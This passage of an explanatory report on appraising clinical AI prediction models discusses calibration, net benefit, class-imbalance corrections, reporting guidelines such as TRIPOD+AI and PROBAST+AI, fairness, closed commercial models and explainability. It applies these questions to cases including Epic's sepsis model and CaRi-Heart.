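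Some researchers argue that, for rare outcomes, the AUROC can be high even when most of the patients a model flags are false alarms. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects false alarms directly. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC is only meant to measure ranking, and that the precision-recall curve ignores people the model correctly does not flag, even though sparing them treatment is part of the model's value. Net benefit accounts for false alarms better because it weights them by the harm they cause.

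### A worked example of calibration and net benefit

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. Model A is well calibrated. Model B ranks the patients in the same order but doubles every risk, so it flags everyone whose risk under model A is at least 5%. At the 10% threshold, each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

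| Strategy | People treated | With a heart attack | Without | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 70 | 230 | (70 − 230/9) / 1,000 = 0.044 |
| Model B | 600 | 92 | 508 | (92 − 508/9) / 1,000 = 0.036 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | (100 − 900/9) / 1,000 = 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models have the same AUROC. Model B detects 22 more heart attacks but leads to 278 more people being treated unnecessarily, which at this threshold counts as much as missing about 31 heart attacks. Its net benefit is therefore lower by about 9 true positives per 1,000 patients.

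Model B is still better than treating everyone or no one, so a poorly calibrated model can be useful. The result also depends on the threshold. If the treatment were safe enough that doctors would give it at a risk of 5%, they would be right to treat the 600 people model B flags, though they would still be telling patients the wrong risk. A decision curve therefore covers a range of thresholds. Doctors and patients should choose that range based on the benefits and harms of treatment, and a developer should not pick the threshold that makes the model look best.

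For diagnostic models, some researchers compare the AI with doctors instead. Van Smeden and colleagues cite a 2019 review of deep learning for medical images, in which only 17% of studies made this comparison on data the model had not learned from. In a fair test, the doctors also have a realistic amount of time and the patient information they would normally have.

### Correcting for rare outcomes can damage calibration

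When an outcome is rare, developers often balance the training data. They may discard patients without the outcome (undersampling), copy patients who have it (oversampling), or create artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones (SMOTE). Van Smeden has worked on several studies of how this balancing affects prediction models.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome and the developers discard 800 of the 900 who do not, half of the remaining patients have the outcome, so the odds are nine times too high. A logistic regression trained on these data will predict a risk of 50% for a patient whose true risk is 10%, and about 16% for one whose true risk is 2%.

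*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested all three methods with logistic regression, in simulations and on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. In the real data, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without correction, but the corrected models strongly overestimated risk. After undersampling, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 18%. At thresholds of 30% and above, the corrected models had negative net benefit, so treating no one would have been better than using them.

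Balancing is appealing because it finds more cases, but van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results by lowering the uncorrected model's threshold, which left its predicted risks intact. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected logistic regression detected only 31% of the cancers, whereas the corrected models detected around 70%. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19% gave results similar to those of the corrected models.

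*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024), again with van Smeden as last author, extended the simulations to methods such as random forests and XGBoost. In all 18 scenarios, models without a correction were calibrated at least as well as those with one. Recalibrating the corrected models did not always fix their calibration.

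An independent team has since found much the same with data from real patients, which may be more complex than simulated data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. One dataset covered coronary artery disease in people with chest pain, and another covered cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes. None of the three methods improved the AUROC overall, and all of them made the predicted risks less accurate.

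However, *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, a single case study, reported that balancing significantly raised the AUROC of most algorithms, although the models then overestimated risk. It argues that such models can still be useful when doctors only need to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Before accepting a gain like this, a reader should check that the researchers balanced only the training data. If they copied patients' records before splitting the data, the same person can appear in both the training and the test set.

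## Can others inspect the model, and is it fair to use?

### Question 9: did the researchers follow reporting guidelines?

Readers can tell that researchers copied patients' records before splitting the data only if the paper describes how the data were prepared. Van Smeden and colleagues want papers to give enough detail for another team to get exactly the same results from the original data, and for a team with different data to build the model again and get similar results.

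In 2022 the standard guideline for reporting prediction models was TRIPOD, from 2015, and a version for AI was still in preparation. That version, TRIPOD+AI, which van Smeden co-wrote, appeared in the *BMJ* in April 2024. It replaces the 2015 checklist and covers both regression and machine learning. Its 27 items follow the order of a paper, from the title to the discussion, and a separate 13-item list covers the abstract.

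Many items require the researchers to report their answers to the earlier questions. They should justify a new model if others exist, say where and when they collected the data, and explain how they chose the sample size and handled missing values. If they corrected for a rare outcome, they should say why and how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. They should also publish the model in a form that lets others calculate predictions for new patients, such as an equation or code. Other items cover what the researchers did about fairness, whether patients helped to plan the study, and what a user should do when an input is missing or of poor quality.

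TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper could satisfy its item on testing by stating that the developers tested the model on the same patients they had trained it on. Readers would then at least know to ignore the test result.

Koltowski's *AI in cardiology*, an evidence map from January 2026, found that only 5.6% of cardiology studies followed the TRIPOD guideline and only 44.7% declared whether their data were available. Many of these studies probably predate TRIPOD+AI, but the original TRIPOD has been available since 2015.

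### Question 10: did the researchers consider fairness?

A model can be well calibrated overall and badly wrong for some patients. Suppose it predicts an average risk of 10% for both 800 men and 200 women, and 64 of the men and 36 of the women then have a heart attack. That makes 100 heart attacks among 1,000 people, exactly as predicted. But the men's actual risk was 8% and the women's was 18%, so doctors who rely on the model will treat too few women. To find such errors, researchers need to report results separately for each group and have enough events in each.

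Unfairness can also come from the choice of outcome to predict. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. The US system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores, and they were on average sicker than White patients with the same score.

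In a 2019 study in *Science*, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its calibration by race would have revealed little. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. When they predicted a combination of health and cost instead, the disparity fell by 84%.

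Fairness has no single test. One definition requires a predicted risk of 10% to mean the same in every group, and another requires the model to miss the same share of cases in every group. If the disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model usually cannot meet both definitions. Without choosing between such definitions, van Smeden and colleagues ask researchers to acknowledge possible unfairness and investigate it where they can, whatever modelling method they use. Researchers often fail to do even this. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, an October 2026 review of tools for childhood appendicitis, appraised ten studies in detail, none of which included a fairness analysis.

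### Question 11: is the model open to testing, updating and use by others?

Companies sell many AI models without disclosing how they work, and some charge for every patient. Van Smeden and colleagues cite a test for ovarian cancer that costs $897 per patient. They estimate that an external validation would cost more than $400,000 in fees, which would cover about 450 patients. If one in five of them had cancer, the study would include 90 cases, fewer than the 100 recommended in older guidance.

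The commercial sepsis model that did poorly in external validation shows why outside tests are worth doing. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had sold it to hundreds of US hospitals. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to the blog post *When Your AI Model Aces the Test But Flunks Real Life* (2026). At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, about seven in eight of them incorrectly, and caught only 843 (33%) of the sepsis cases.

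These results come from a single health system, and the model may do better elsewhere. A lower threshold would have caught more cases, but with the model's AUROC at 0.63, it would also have produced many more false alarms.

A hospital that finds a model predicts twice the actual risk could recalibrate it using its own records. But if the model has regulatory approval as a medical device, such as the European CE mark, the recalibrated version may need approval again. This requirement protects patients from untested changes, but it can also keep a miscalibrated model in use.

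Regulators have since made updating easier. According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026), a manufacturer in the United States can submit a plan that specifies in advance which changes it may make, how it will test them and when it must return to the old version. The EU and the UK also have procedures for controlled updates. These procedures mainly help manufacturers, so a hospital that wants to recalibrate a closed model still depends on the company.

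### A current case: CaRi-Heart

CaRi-Heart is a commercial AI model from Caristo Diagnostics, a company that grew out of research at the University of Oxford. It looks for signs of inflammation in the fat around the coronary arteries on a routine CT scan. It combines these with visible plaque and risk factors such as age, blood pressure and smoking to estimate a ten-year risk.

In March 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, recommended CaRi-Heart for research only. NICE asked for evidence that CaRi-Heart predicts well in the UK, especially in women, people from different ethnic backgrounds and people whose scans show no coronary artery disease. NICE also wanted to know whether the results change doctors' decisions, whether patients do better and what CaRi-Heart would cost the NHS. NICE's *Review decision* (2025) concluded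 in November that new evidence could materially affect this advice.

NICE recommended CaRi-Heart on 2 December 2026 for everyone in England who has a cardiac CT scan after chest pain (Faisal, 2026, *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance*). The 2022 article does not discuss CaRi-Heart, so applying its questions to the model is this report's assessment, not van Smeden's.

Question 2 has a clear answer, because the model uses a scan that the patient is having anyway. The evidence on questions 6 and 7 is also fairly strong. A study in *JAMA Cardiology* in November 2026 validated the approach in 19,110 patients, according to Faisal. But their median follow-up was 6.7 years, so the researchers could not directly check a ten-year prediction for at least half of them. To answer question 10, a reader also needs separate results for women and for each ethnic group, as NICE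 requested in 2023.

The evidence of benefit is weaker. Faisal reports that in the Oxford team's modelling, the tool prevents 129 cardiac deaths per 5,000 patients, a 12% reduction. This implies that about 1,075 of the 5,000, more than a fifth, would die of heart disease without the tool, so the modelling presumably covers a much longer period than the study's 6.7 years. The result also depends on assumptions about what doctors will do with the tool's results and how well the treatments will work. A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without CaRi-Heart would test those assumptions. For question 11, readers would need to know whether researchers outside the company can run the software on their own patients' scans, and at what price.

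### Question 12: do the researchers avoid reading too much into the model?

Explainable AI methods are meant to compensate for the lack of readable weights in random forests and neural networks. One of the most common, SHAP, takes the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction and divides it among the predictors. A predictor's contribution can depend on which predictors were added before it, so SHAP averages that contribution over every possible order.

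Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%. Knowing only that a patient is 70 raises it to 16%, knowing only that he smokes raises it to 12%, and knowing both raises it to 22%. If age comes first, it adds 6 percentage points and smoking adds another 6. If smoking comes first, it adds 2 points and age adds 10. The SHAP value is the mean over the two orders, which is 8 points for age and 4 for smoking. Together they account for the 12 points above the average risk.

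SHAP values describe the model's calculation, not what would happen if the patient changed something. In the coronary mortality study, laxative prescriptions helped to predict death. SHAP might assign them several points of risk, but if laxatives are only a sign of frailty, stopping them would not help patients live longer. A beneficial drug can look dangerous because doctors give it to sicker patients. A real cause can also have a SHAP value near zero if the model gets the same information from another predictor. As van Smeden and colleagues point out, conclusions about causes require assumptions that researchers have to supply because the data alone cannot.

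Carriero, de Hond, van Smeden and others take this warning further in their 2025 preprint on explainable AI. They use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing, predicting and explaining, as van Smeden noted on Bluesky. Patients and doctors often want a biological or causal explanation because they want to know what to change, but explainable AI methods are poor at providing one. Carriero and colleagues therefore doubt that these methods can provide advice to patients or show whether a model makes medical sense.

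Describing what a model relies on can still help developers find mistakes. Some covid-19 models had learned to recognise the X-ray machines used in covid wards instead of signs of disease in the lungs, according to *When Your AI Model Aces the Test But Flunks Real Life*. A method that highlights the parts of an image a model relies on could expose such a shortcut before the model is used in patient care.

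### The later checklists

Since 2022 van Smeden has helped to write several other lists for different purposes. In October 2023 the *European Heart Journal*'s editors for digital health, innovation and quality standards published *Five critical quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models* (Asselbergs and others, 2023), with van Smeden as a co-author. They ask for complete reporting, a clearly defined intended use, rigorous validation, a large enough sample, and open code and software. None of the criteria is specifically about fairness or explanation. But the editors go further than the twelve questions do in addressing whether a model is beneficial. They warn that good predictions do not prove that a model improves medical decisions, and they recommend studies of its impact, such as randomised trials, in the passages quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *5 key criteria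 for AI prediction models in cardiology*.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), with van Smeden as last author, offers a more thorough appraisal. It updates the tool that the covid-19 reviewers had used. The original had 20 questions, while the new version has 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, in the same four domains. Users rate the quality of the development methods and the risk of bias in the evaluation results. Separate ratings are useful because a model built with poor methods may still perform well in a sound test, and good methods don't guarantee that the model was tested well. Users also judge whether the model suits the patients and setting they have in mind.

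A full PROBAST+AI assessment takes time, and journals receive many papers on new models. *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026), again with van Smeden as last author, proposes five questions for a first look at models in published or submitted papers. The questions are meant to address three obstacles that keep models out of clinical care: insufficient reporting, poor performance beyond the development population, and a lack of accessible, user-friendly software.

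In February 2026 the *European Heart Journal* also published *Updated critical quality criteria for real-world artificial intelligence implementation* (Oikonomou, Asselbergs and others, 2026). As the title indicates, these criteria are for putting AI into practice, while the 2023 criteria were for studies that develop or validate a model.

| List | Mainly for | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve questions, 2022 | Clinicians | Judging whether a model could add value to care |
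| Five criteria, 2023 | Researchers and journal editors | Setting a minimum standard for studies |
| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | Researchers | Deciding what to report |
| PROBAST+AI, 2025 | Systematic reviewers and other appraisers | Rating quality, risk of bias and applicability |
| Five questions, 2026 | Editors, peer reviewers and clinicians | Making a first appraisal |
| Updated criteria, 2026 | People bringing AI into practice | Judging real-world implementation |

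### Objections to the checklists

The twelve questions have no pass mark, so two careful readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A total score would make the verdicts more uniform, but it could hide a single fault that rules a model out. The lack of a pass mark is a bigger problem for a hospital choosing among several models, which would find PROBAST+AI's structured ratings more useful.

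Another objection is that most of the questions apply equally to models without AI. Van Smeden and colleagues partly concede this, and the later tools TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI go further by covering regression as well. Moons and colleagues call a strict division between statistics and AI a "false dichotomy". The objection is a fair criticism of the article's title, but it hardly weakens the questions, and it means that doctors should also ask them about the older scores they already use. The questions on sample size and openness do matter more for AI, though.

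The most serious objection is that strict tools fail almost every study. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, a 2021 review of machine-learning models in medicine, used the original PROBAST and rated 148 of 171 analyses, or 87%, at high risk of bias. Under PROBAST, a high risk in any of the four domains makes the overall rating high. Even if 60% of studies passed each domain independently, only 13% would pass all four. A rating that nearly every study receives does not help a doctor choose between models, and it does not show how large the bias is.

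The rating does seem to help predict how well a model will perform in new patients. Venema and colleagues (2021) used a short form of PROBAST to rate 556 externally validated cardiovascular models and classified 95% as having a high risk of bias. In new patients, the high-risk models typically lost about 12% of their discrimination above chance, and the few low-risk models lost about 1%. But results varied widely within the high-risk group, and some of those models still performed well. A reader should therefore look at which item a study failed and how much that fault could have changed the result.

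Evidence that checklists have changed practice is harder to find. Journals are adopting them. For example, *Europace* is adding the European Heart Rhythm Association's AI checklist to its submission requirements, according to *Quick Dive*, an interview on a German cardiology website. But adoption does not show that studies get better. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, from 2026, still rated nearly all prediction studies at high risk of bias and found limited adherence to TRIPOD+AI. A better test of a checklist's effect would compare a journal's papers from before and after it introduced one, alongside papers from similar journals without a checklist.
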